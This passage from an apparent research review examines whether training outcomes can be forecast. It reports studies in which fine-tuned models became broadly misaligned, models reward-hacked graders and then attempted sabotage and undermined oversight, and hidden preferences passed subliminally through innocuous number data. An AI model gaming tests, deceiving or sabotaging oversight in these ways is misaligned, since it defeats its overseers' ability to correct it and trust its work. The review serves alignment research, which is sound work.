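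The prediction that a composite task emerges no earlier than either of its parts was less accurate, holding in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite came before one part, and in three it came before both. All three involved giving a word's first letter. Liu and colleagues stress that the dependencies come from how the tasks were designed, and that a model may produce the answer another way. A forecast based only on the logic of the tasks would have been wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

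Liu and colleagues also tried to predict a composite's whole learning curve from the model's internal geometry. They computed a vector for each task by averaging activations over prompts that the model answered correctly. They then estimated a held-out composite's accuracy at each checkpoint from the accuracies of other tasks at that checkpoint, giving the most weight to tasks with nearby vectors. If the nearest tasks had accuracies of 60% and 80%, the estimate would be about 70%. The average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, and the average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points.

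R² here is a squared correlation, so a predicted curve with the right shape gets a high R² even at the wrong height. When Liu and colleagues allowed only simple tasks as neighbours, R² for the 13-billion-weight OLMo-2 rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error also rose, from 10 points to 24. Composite tasks apparently have something in common that the simple tasks they combine lack.

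The method also doesn't yet predict what a new training run will produce. The vector for the held-out task comes from correct answers, so the model must already be able to do the task, and the other tasks' scores come from the same run. The method reconstructs a missing curve afterwards, which may be useful for monitoring.

### Mode-hopping

An emergence time records only the first success, so it doesn't show whether the model later loses the skill. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that some successes come and go throughout pretraining. They wrote tests in which a shallow pattern and the real task lead to different answers. In one test, the prompt lists arithmetic problems whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, then gives a problem that breaks the pattern, such as 68 − 60. A model that follows the pattern gives the next number in the sequence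 instead of the correct answer, 8.

OLMo3-32B got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping. The model suddenly switches back and forth between a shallow pattern and a general solution, while its training loss and scores on ordinary benchmarks look stable.

They ran six tests of this kind on OLMo3 and a second open model, Apertus. In one, the prompt labels good film reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive", and the model has to follow these examples instead of using the labels' usual meanings. Another uses surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. In a third, the prompt gives about 90 ordinary facts about a historical figure without naming him. OLMo3-32B identified Hitler about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens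 onwards, but its accuracy on further questions, such as who his doctor was, swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. There were only five test questions per figure, so one question can move that score by up to 20 points. The arithmetic test is better evidence because it has nearly 500 questions.

Wen and colleagues checked several less interesting explanations:

- Scores on ten ordinary datasets were steady across pretraining, so the models were not simply erratic on everything.
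- The probabilities of the right and wrong answers swung too, so an all-or-nothing scoring rule did not create the effect.
- One extra training step barely changed the results, even with a large learning rate.
- Averaging the weights of five checkpoints along the curve reduced the swings without removing them.

Their explanation is that general and shallow circuits compete for limited room in the network, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which circuits prevail. To test this, they continued pretraining a checkpoint of OLMo3-32B on text that had favoured one kind of circuit or the other in the original run. Each selection kept the model on the intended side in the arithmetic test, while randomly chosen text left it hopping between the two sides. This is one test on one model, but it is a rare case in this literature of researchers changing the supposed cause and seeing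 the expected effect.

OLMo3's pretraining text was in random order, so stretches of it differ only by chance. If the explanation is right, data order matters in large language models as well as in LeDoux's small networks.

More weights help somewhat. The 7-billion-weight version of OLMo3 stayed near 0% throughout pretraining on one letter-counting test that the larger model often passed. But the larger model showed the same instability on harder tests, and a checkpoint that generalized on one dataset often failed on a similar one. Across checkpoints, generalization on two standard collections of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43.

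These results are consistent with the stable order that Liu and colleagues found. Their tasks contain no wrong pattern that a model could easily follow instead, so they measure whether a model can do something at all. The mode-hopping tests measure which of two available computations controls the answer, much as placing a sapphire beside a dull diamond shows which feature an agent follows. On this evidence, it is much easier to forecast whether a model can do something than which computation will control its answer.

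The instability extends to fine-tuning. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misaligned in unrelated conversations. Wen and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning to successive pretraining checkpoints. Some became measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly. Although these checkpoints shared an architecture, a seed and most of their training text, a forecast made for one could get even the direction of the effect wrong for a neighbouring one. Wen and colleagues suggest that the representations fine-tuning builds on may break and recover during pretraining, but they have not shown this directly.

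Tests that take little compute may still help a developer choose a checkpoint before fine-tuning it. Wen and colleagues picked one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. After the same training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general post-training, the earlier checkpoint scored 53% and the later one 21% on resisting attacks that write the start of the model's reply for it. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the last one from pretraining. The evidence is weak because it comes from two checkpoints chosen as extremes and a few others for comparison, but Wen and colleagues did choose the two before fine-tuning them.

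### When the loss acts on a concept

Internal changes often come before changes in behaviour, as with the image generator that could draw women with hats long before it did so on request. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports a similar delay in OLMo-2-7B. When a text gives facts about several people, a model can look up a fact by the person's position in the order of mention instead of by name. Over ten checkpoints, the model's representation of a question came to reflect this order before the model could use it to find the answer.

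Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, try to measure when the loss is acting on a particular concept. They first train a probe for the concept, such as a word's part of speech, which gives a set of directions in the activations. Then they calculate how sensitive the loss is to each activation and find the share π of that sensitivity, measured in squares, that lies along the concept's directions. If the concept has k directions out of d, a random choice of directions would capture k/d on average. Their measure is

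engagement = log₂[π / (k/d)]

concept energy = engagement for the real concept − engagement for a control.

The control is a probe for labels that the experimenters assign to words at random. Suppose a concept takes up 16 of 1,024 dimensions, so its chance share is 1/64. If the concept captures 1/8 of the sensitivity, its engagement is 3. If the control captures 1/32, its engagement is 1, and the concept energy is the difference, 2.

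Wang and colleagues followed 12 concepts through 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. The concepts included word frequency, parts of speech, grammatical relations and types of noun. For each one, they compared the time of an energy event with the time at which the probe's performance, after subtracting that of its control, rose fastest. The counts depend on what qualifies as the energy event:

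| Energy event | Pythia-410M: before / same time / after | Pythia-1B: before / same time / after |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest peak | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total positive energy reached | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

The main claim, that energy usually peaks before a concept becomes easy to decode, rests on the first row, which uses the first peak of the energy curve. This definition is the most favourable to the claim, because a curve's first peak can never come after its highest. Wang and colleagues chose it because their hypothesis concerns the first time the loss acts on a concept. The choice matters a good deal, because about 45% of the layer-by-layer curves have more than one peak. With the halfway definition, energy comes first for only a third of the concepts.

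In Pythia-410M, the internal signals for subject-verb agreement changed before the model's behaviour did. The probe's performance rose fastest around step 297, the energy first peaked around step 357, and accuracy on a grammar test rose fastest around step 1,414. Monitoring the internal signals would have given about 1,000 steps of warning, but the ordinary probe gave it just as early as the energy did.

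Concept energy is more informative than the training step at which a concept appears, because it connects the concept to the loss shaping it. It doesn't explain why the loss begins to act on one concept at step 100 and on another much later. Wang and colleagues also warn that it is not evidence that the model uses the concept. Because the measure starts from a labelled probe, it can track a diamond concept only if someone has already decided to look for one.

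### The bifurcation account and the feature lottery

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes a signal that needs no labels. The method attaches a passive observer to a network, which describes the network's activations as K round clusters of equal width without influencing training. The clusters' precision β is one divided by their variance, so a higher β means narrower clusters. Yang asks when it becomes unstable for all the cluster centres to sit together at the average activation. If the activations have variance σ² in some direction, the curvature of the observer's loss for moving the centres apart in that direction is

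(β/K)(1 − βσ²).

Positive curvature pushes the centres back together, and negative curvature pushes them apart. The sign changes first in the direction with the largest variance, at a critical precision of β_c = 1/σ²_max. If the largest variance is 4, β_c is 0.25. At β = 0.2 the bracket equals 0.2 and the centres stay together, and at β = 0.3 it equals −0.2 and they separate. This split is called a bifurcation, and Yang defines a concept as emerging when it occurs.

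A network can meet the definition long before it can use what it has learned. In small transformers trained on addition modulo 97, β passed β_c at about step 37, but the networks generalized only at about step 8,900. The delay depended on weight decay, a common setting that keeps shrinking the weights during training. With a tenth as much decay, generalization took about 147,000 steps. Without decay, β passed β_c just as early, but none of the three networks generalized within 50,000 steps, even though they ended with a higher β/β_c than any network that did generalize. A forecaster therefore also needs to know the weight decay. Yang's rule relating weight decay to the delay is a curve fitted to this one task.

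The method runs into a problem with language models. In the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, the largest variance is about 380 times the average, so the observer starts past the critical point and there is no crossing to detect. Yang instead studied a sparse autoencoder trained to reconstruct this layer's activations while Pythia stayed frozen.

After 1,000 of the autoencoder's 20,000 training steps, Yang ranked its dictionary items by purity, the share of an item's 100 most strongly activating tokens that belong to the same part of speech. By the end of training, items from the top tenth of that early ranking had an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth and 0.22 for chance. Yang calls this a feature lottery because an item's early advantage comes partly from random starting values and tends to last. Early purity only partly predicted final purity, with a rank correlation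 of 0.41.

This result concerns the autoencoder, whose training began after Pythia's had finished. It doesn't show when Pythia learned its own concepts or suggest that a language model settles them in the first 5% of pretraining. It does matter for checking a forecast, because if chance helps decide which dictionary items become clean, one autoencoder may lack a clear item for diamond that another, trained on the same layer, would have had.

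### Following features with crosscoders

Sparse autoencoders trained on different checkpoints learn different dictionaries, so their features don't correspond. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints, so researchers can see which features the checkpoints share and which belong to only one of them. Xuyang Ge and co-workers applied crosscoders to pretraining in 2025. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) also did so, using pairs and triplets of checkpoints.

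Bayazit and colleagues also estimated how an item's causal effect on a task divides between checkpoints. In one comparison of Pythia checkpoints, the shares for an item that detects the word ending "-ists" were 0.45 after 1 billion tokens, 0.41 after 4 billion and 0.14 after 286 billion. A concept that researchers find in a partly trained model may therefore have a smaller role by the end of training.

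Like a sparse autoencoder, a crosscoder needs no list of concepts, but it works less well when the checkpoints it compares are far apart in training. In those cases, more dictionary items never became active, and replacing the real activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised the model's loss by about 0.35, while in other comparisons the increase was mostly below 0.2. The researchers could not identify a meaning for some items. Since a crosscoder needs activations from every checkpoint it compares, it can show when the model learned a feature only after the model has learned it.

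### Do large models converge on the same representations?

If separately trained models end up with the same representations, a forecaster could expect concepts found in today's models to appear in future ones. In their 2024 Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Minyoung Huh and co-workers made the strong claim that as networks become more capable, their representations approach a common statistical model of the world, even when one network learns from images and another from text.

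The evidence consists largely of similarity scores that rise with model size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that size alone can raise these scores. In wide networks, many scores that compare overall geometry are above zero even for unrelated representations, by an amount that grows with the ratio of dimensions to test items. Depth can also raise the scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances to produce a high score by chance.

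Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the test items in one model, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge. They repeat the whole comparison many times with shuffled items, including the search for the best pair of layers, and count only similarity above what shuffling usually produces. After this correction, the trend towards global convergence largely disappeared. The models still agreed about which items are closest to a given item, but did not similarly agree about how far away those items are.

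You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that the global measures in this comparison differed from the local one in more than scope, because they also depended on numerical quantities such as distances and correlations. They therefore built a global measure that, like the local one, ignores the sizes of distances. It connects all the items into a tree for each model by repeatedly adding the shortest link between two separate groups, then counts the links that two models' trees share. After the same correction, this overlap generally grew with the models' capacity.

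You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how well the two models agree about its length:

weight = e^(−|ln(length in model 1 / length in model 2)| / τ).

If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, but only about 0.00007 when τ is 0.01. The trend towards convergence flattened as τ got smaller, for both neighbours and trees. Very small values of τ give substantial weight only to almost perfect matches, so flattening is expected there. Even so, both teams find that larger models become more alike in which things they represent as related, and much less so in exact distances. The teams still disagree about whether this similarity extends beyond close neighbours, but the tree measure is a good reason to think it does.

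This gives a forecaster some support for a grade 3 claim about a common concept. If many current models group diamonds with other gemstones, a new model trained on similar data will probably do so too. It gives weaker support for the claim that a linear probe could find a diamond direction, because two models can give diamonds the same neighbours but arrange them differently. The support is also weaker for rarer content words, on which Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel found larger differences between models with different seeds.

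Convergence provides no evidence about the concept's role in decisions. The similarity measures compare only how networks arrange their inputs, so an agent that walks to diamonds and one that walks to the shiniest object could have a perfect similarity score.

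## Controlled experiments on fine-tuning

Researchers can fine-tune copies of one pretrained model on slightly different data and compare what the copies do, to find out what makes one network act on diamonds and another on shine. Because all the copies start with the same concepts, these experiments bear on the second half of Turner's forecast, in which a network that already has a diamond concept comes to act on it. Fine-tuning also takes much less compute than pretraining, so researchers can try many datasets.

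### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers in conversations unrelated to programming. On a set of questions chosen to reveal the change, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* later published the work.

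*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two control datasets that did not have this effect. One contained secure code, and the other contained insecure code that the request presented as educational. The second is more informative because its answers still had security flaws. Learning to write insecure code is therefore not enough to make a model malicious. It also matters whether the request gives an innocent reason for the flaws.

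Before publishing, Betley and co-workers showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. The survey measured surprise rather than probability, and it tested intuition because no theory existed that could have produced a forecast. Still, researchers rarely record what experts expect before a result is known.

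The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. They wrote correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set. Wrong answers from any field made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, one model suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, though it would have been easy to guess the opposite.

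Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, but misalignment spread in many of these runs too. They suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify in training because the model already represents it.

The amount of bad data needed to cause misalignment depends on the field. In health, misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong, while for code it took a dataset with 75% insecure answers. The misalignment was easy to reverse. Training on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.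 The habit of writing insecure code can therefore persist after the broad misalignment is mostly gone, although the same fine-tuning produced both. Wen and colleagues found that the starting checkpoint can change even the direction of the effect.

### Why training finds the broad solution

A model could lower its loss on the insecure-code data by learning either "write insecure code" or "act like a malicious character". The data don't distinguish between these rules, just as Turner's training rooms don't distinguish diamonds from shine. Wang and colleagues looked for the second rule inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from pretraining text, then ranked its 2.1 million dictionary items by how much more active they became after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding each item's direction to the activations.

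The most effective item ranked tenth. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its change in activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others.

They propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Some of these characters give bad advice, so strengthening their representation makes the bad advice in the fine-tuning data more probable and lowers the loss. The same characters behave badly in other ways, and the model picks up those behaviours too. This is a plausible grade 4 explanation, but they found the item by studying models they already knew to be misaligned.

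The toxic persona's activity works as an early warning of misalignment. When only 5% of the training answers were bad, it had already increased, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. A developer could use this signal to stop a run early or check a dataset, but only after doing some fine-tuning.

The persona account leaves open why training doesn't settle on the narrow rule. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner (not Alex Turner) and co-workers studied this question in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They first showed that a model can learn the narrow rule if the loss also penalises it for changing its answers on other topics. They then found that the broad solution was more efficient than the narrow one, meaning that it reached a lower training loss for a given size of change to the model. It was also more stable, meaning that its loss rose less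 when they disturbed it.

The efficiency result resembles that of the two-stone agent, whose shine signal was three times as strong as its diamond signal. Stability is close to what the learning coefficient measures. Both parts of the theory therefore favour the broad solution. But Soligo and co-workers had to train both solutions to compare them, and they knew which one to expect. To predict emergent misalignment, someone would have had to think of the malicious-character rule and then estimate its efficiency from the pretrained model.

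In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that misalignment has one shared direction. They rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks in which a function outputs the same advice, and made similar changes to other datasets. The code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. They then compared the misalignment directions of models trained on different datasets. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The similarity between the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04.

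The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Li and colleagues lowered this rate to 1.30% by removing the model's own misalignment direction, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%. A developer who assumes that all models share one misalignment direction could therefore make a model more misaligned by removing it.

Li and colleagues also argue against the persona account itself. After fine-tuning on insecure code, models behaved worst on questions that had been close to the training data in the original model's activations. Instructing models to act evil produced no such pattern on average across four models, so Li and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models did not simply switch to an evil persona. But the four models differed widely. For Olmo, the instruction produced about as strong a pattern as fine-tuning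 did, with rank correlations of −0.66 and −0.65. For Gemma, it produced a strong pattern in the opposite direction, at +0.69. The result is weak evidence against a persona, also because a persona could be active mainly on questions that resemble the training data.

The two accounts differ less than they appear to. Wang and colleagues also found that different datasets led to different mixtures of bad behaviour, and that insecure code was the most unusual. A forecaster therefore probably needs to predict which of several characters a dataset will strengthen and which questions will bring that character out, rather than only whether the model will become misaligned.

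### Reward hacking with and without permission

In reward hacking, a model gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and co-workers at Anthropic reported that models which learned to do this in real training environments also became misaligned in other ways, including attempts at sabotage. When the researchers stated in the training prompt that such hacks were acceptable, the models still hacked more than 99% of the time, but their misalignment on other tests fell by 75–90%.

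The grader gave the same rewards for the same hacks in both runs. Someone who knew only what the grader rewarded, and that the model had learned to do it, would have made the same forecast for both runs and been wrong about one. This supports Turner's comparison of the loss to a chisel. The training process as a whole may still determine the outcome, because the prompt is part of the model's input and changes the gradients. A theory that takes the full training data into account could therefore still predict both runs correctly.

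A calculation shows how the prompt could have this effect. Suppose a model's tendency to hack is the sum of a general tendency and an effect of the prompt, both measured in log-odds, where 0 means a probability of 50%. Before training, the general tendency is −4. A neutral prompt adds nothing, so the model hacks about 2% of the time. A permissive prompt adds 5, so the model hacks 73% of the time. To reach 95%, a log-odds of about 2.9, training must raise the general tendency by about 6.9 under the neutral prompt but only by about 1.9 under the permissive one. If we test both trained models with the neutral prompt, the one trained with the neutral prompt hacks 95% of the time and the one trained with the permissive prompt about 11%.

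The educational control in the insecure-code experiment probably worked in much the same way. Researchers now do this deliberately and call it inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment from several datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. The instruction is left out when the model is used.

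The calculation also implies that some of the trait will remain and that a prompt resembling the training prompt will bring it back. If a new prompt adds 3 to the log-odds, the original model hacks 27% of the time and the inoculated model 72%. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes the same pattern in practice. The model ties the trait to the training prompt, and restoring or paraphrasing that prompt brings back the wider misalignment.

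Harmless prompts can also have this effect, which makes the problem more serious. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculated GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers under instructions such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that brought the behaviour back most strongly were those whose activations in the model were closest to the inoculation prompt's. Similarity in wording alone was less informative. Prompts describing an honest assistant and an evil one may produce similar activations because both describe an assistant's character, though nobody has established that.

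Moving the inoculation to an earlier training stage also leaves some misalignment. In one comparison from *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), inoculated models later fine-tuned on risky advice gave misaligned answers to 17% of questions outside the training topic, versus 41% for models without inoculation. On questions within the topic, the rates were 21% and 49%. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced misalignment more within the topic and about equally outside it.

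The effect of reward hacking also varies between set-ups even without inoculation. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems, the models scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. Knowing that a model will learn to hack is therefore not enough to predict which wider behaviours will come with it.

### Subliminal learning and the one-step theorem

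In subliminal learning, the training data look innocent, whereas a person reading the data in the earlier experiments could at least suspect a problem. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the preference, then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. When the student and teacher had started from the same model, the student often came to prefer owls too.

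Cloud and co-workers also proved a theorem about why this can happen. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. We then train the student to match the teacher's output on some unrelated input. Let J be the list of slopes of that output with respect to the weights. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about J · Δ, so with a squared-error loss and learning rate ε, the student's first update is

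update = ε (J · Δ) J.

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, we multiply the update by the teacher's change:

update · Δ = ε (J · Δ)².

A square can't be negative, so the student's update never points away from the teacher's change, on any input. If the teacher's change was a gradient step on some loss, such as one that is lower when the model prefers owls, the student's update also lowers that loss or leaves it the same, as long as both steps are small.

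For example, suppose the teacher's two weights changed by 0.3 and 0.1, and the unrelated output has slopes of 1 and −1. Then J · Δ is 0.2. With ε = 0.5, the student's weights change by 0.1 and −0.1. The second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the overlap with the teacher's change is still positive, at 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02. If the slopes were 1 and −3, J · Δ would be zero and the student would learn nothing. The theorem therefore guarantees that the overlap is never negative, but not that it is large.

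This is a rare case in which the mathematics of gradient descent explains a change in behaviour that is not mentioned in the training data. The argument needs no list of concepts and would apply equally to a preference for diamonds. It also shows why the shared starting point matters. A student that starts with different weights has different slopes, so its update is no longer guaranteed to line up with the teacher's change.

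*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) works out the same argument for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs that are not used in the teacher's training. The student is trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, but it also learns to recognise digits. Both sets of outputs depend on the same hidden layers, so training the extra outputs also changes the digit outputs.

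Li and colleagues conclude from their equations that increasing the number of extra outputs should transfer more of the skill, and that noise should work better than real images of something else because it affects more of the network's internal directions. Their experiments matched both conclusions, but researchers already knew that noise worked better, so that part is an explanation after the fact.

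### What happens over many steps

The theorem covers a single small step, but real training takes thousands. After the first step, the student's slopes differ from those at the shared starting point, so later updates could in principle undo the effect. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether this happens in the digit network, using 100 seeds. The student recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

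At each step, they compared the gradient for matching the extra outputs with the gradient for recognising digits. The two pointed in slightly similar directions on 78% of steps, but the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. The gradients were therefore almost perpendicular. Kitkana and Arora then subtracted the part of the student's gradient that helped with digits, whenever there was one:

new gradient = g − [(g · t) / (t · t)] t,

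where g is the gradient for the extra outputs and t the gradient for digits. Accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. A component that typically made up around a hundredth of the gradient's length was responsible for the entire skill.

This is good causal evidence that the mechanism in the theorem still operates in long runs, at least in this network. But the theorem predicts little, since accuracy ranged from 26% to 76% across seeds with the same set-up. Kitkana and Arora also tested a method that keeps the student close to its starting point early in training. It weakened the alignment at first, but final accuracy was still 49%.

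*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) identifies another risk in extrapolating from one gradient step to many. In language models, an error that is barely detectable in a single gradient can dominate the result of a long run. This helps explain why subliminal learning experiments usually need tens of thousands of examples.

### Subliminal learning in language models

The theorem only partly covers the best-known experiment. The teacher was prompted to prefer owls, so its weights were the same as the student's initial weights and Δ was zero. The student was also trained only on the numbers the teacher sampled, not on the teacher's full probabilities. Cloud and co-workers also found the effect with fine-tuned teachers, but the prompted version needs a different explanation.

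Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured the average shift that the instruction causes in the teacher's activations and found that fine-tuning shifts the student's activations in much the same direction. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the shift in the student after fine-tuning removed more than half of the preference. When the shift for an animal did not change the original model's preferences, the preference for that animal did not transfer to the student either, so testing the shift on the original model helps somewhat in predicting which preferences will transfer.

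Researchers soon disagreed about how general the effect is. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds a correction to each table of weights. The correction is the product of two thin tables, whose width is called the rank. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, rank 8 means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues reported that transfer also required an optimizer such as Adam and failed with plain SGD.

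Nief and colleagues found an equally strong dependence on the prompt. They fine-tuned one student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, with an instruction that introduced the model as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in up to 98% of its answers when tested with the same instruction, but in only about 1% when the instruction introduced it as Qwen. As with inoculation, the model had tied the trait to features of the training prompt, so researchers who tested it only with a different prompt would have almost entirely missed the trait.

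Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that subliminal learning requires neither LoRA nor Adam. They produced it in the small model Pythia-160M by training all the weights with plain SGD, although SGD needed a much higher learning rate. They also varied what the teacher and student had in common before fine-tuning, and compared each student with control students trained on an ordinary model's numbers.

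| What the Pythia teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Typical rise in preference in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same pretrained model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

These results show that a trait can pass between models with different initial weights, contrary to what *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues. They are compatible with the theorem, which establishes only a sufficient condition for transfer. For a language model, the relevant initial weights are those of the pretrained model at the start of fine-tuning, not the random weights before pretraining. Only the models in the first row share those weights, and the effect there is by far the strongest. The theorem does not explain the results in the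 other rows.

Part of the explanation may be how often the teacher's answers begin with each number. Tang and colleagues produced random sequences that matched these frequencies. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, the random sequences still carried 40–92% of the preference, but in OLMo models they carried only 5–36%. A mechanism that explains much of an effect in one family of models may therefore explain little of it in another.

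They also tested different pretraining checkpoints as teachers and students. In one version of the experiment, a teacher from step 2,000 could pass a preference to much later students, but later teachers passed almost nothing to a student from step 2,000. In another version, they modeled the strength of transfer between two checkpoints as a teacher score multiplied by a student score, with a correction for how close the checkpoints were in training. This rule predicted 90–97% of the variation in pairs left out of the fit. The rule is useful, but researchers must run many of the pairs before they can apply it.

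The teacher's behaviour does not fully predict what the student will learn. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer bears using invented documents, and varied where in each document the preference appeared. Teachers trained with it at the beginning preferred bears about as strongly as those trained with it at the end, but passed on much less of the preference to their students. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes acquires a related preference more strongly than the teacher's own, so a forecast could be right about the kind of preference but wrong about the specific colour or animal.

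Most of this evidence concerns favourite animals, trees and colours, which are easy to count but matter little. In the Pythia models, the strongest transfer between different models also tended to come after long training that made the students worse at ordinary language. These results may therefore be a poor guide to commercial models, even though those are often trained on other models' outputs.

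### Odd generalization, and whether one test is enough

In December 2025, Betley and a different group of colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the nineteenth century. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless facts about Hitler, like those in the mode-hopping tests, and it took on his persona.

A model trained on old bird names can make them more probable by writing as if it lived in the nineteenth century, because those names are common in books from that time. This explanation seems obvious in hindsight, but the data also fit a model that simply uses old bird names, or one that imitates a museum catalogue. The efficiency argument might explain why the model learned to write as if it lived in the nineteenth century, but nobody used it to predict that result. As with insecure code, the hard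 part would have been thinking of the right candidate.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined, in a relatively simple setting, whether a fine-tuned model's result on one unusual test holds for others. They fine-tuned language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge the logical relationship between two sentences, using at most 128 examples from one dataset. They then tested the models on seven other datasets for the same task. OPT-30B, trained on one of these datasets, got 86.0% right on a second and 49.7% on a third, where guessing would give 50%.

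Test scores can rise together just because a model gets better at the task in general. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues predicted each test score from the model's score on the kind of data it was trained on, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score to get a residual. If a checkpoint is predicted to get 60% on two tests and it gets 65% and 57%, the residuals are +5 and −3. They correlated these residuals across the checkpoints of a fine-tuning run.

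The study found no general pattern in how the tests correlated. Two tests could have a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and the correlations did not get stronger in larger models. The study covers a single task and models of up to 32 billion weights, so it can't establish whether the same is true of malicious behaviour or of the newest models. But it is a reason for caution about the results above, many of which depend on a few dozen questions or fewer. If an agent walks past a bright sapphire to reach a dull diamond, we would still have to test whether it also walks past cut glass.

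## Attempts to forecast fine-tuning before it is run

Most explanations of the fine-tuning results above came after the experiments. A forecast faces a stricter test, since it must be made before training and then scored against a simple baseline. The baseline matters because an easy guess can score well. If only one fine-tuning run in five produces a certain failure, a forecaster who always answers "no" is right 80% of the time without reading the data.

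### Running the training data through the untuned model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tested whether a model's activations on the training data already reveal what the data will teach it. They ran each training example through the untuned model, recorded the activations at the last token, and averaged them over the examples. This gave one vector h per layer. They then asked the untuned model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, while adding the vector to its activations:

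new activation = old activation + α × h.

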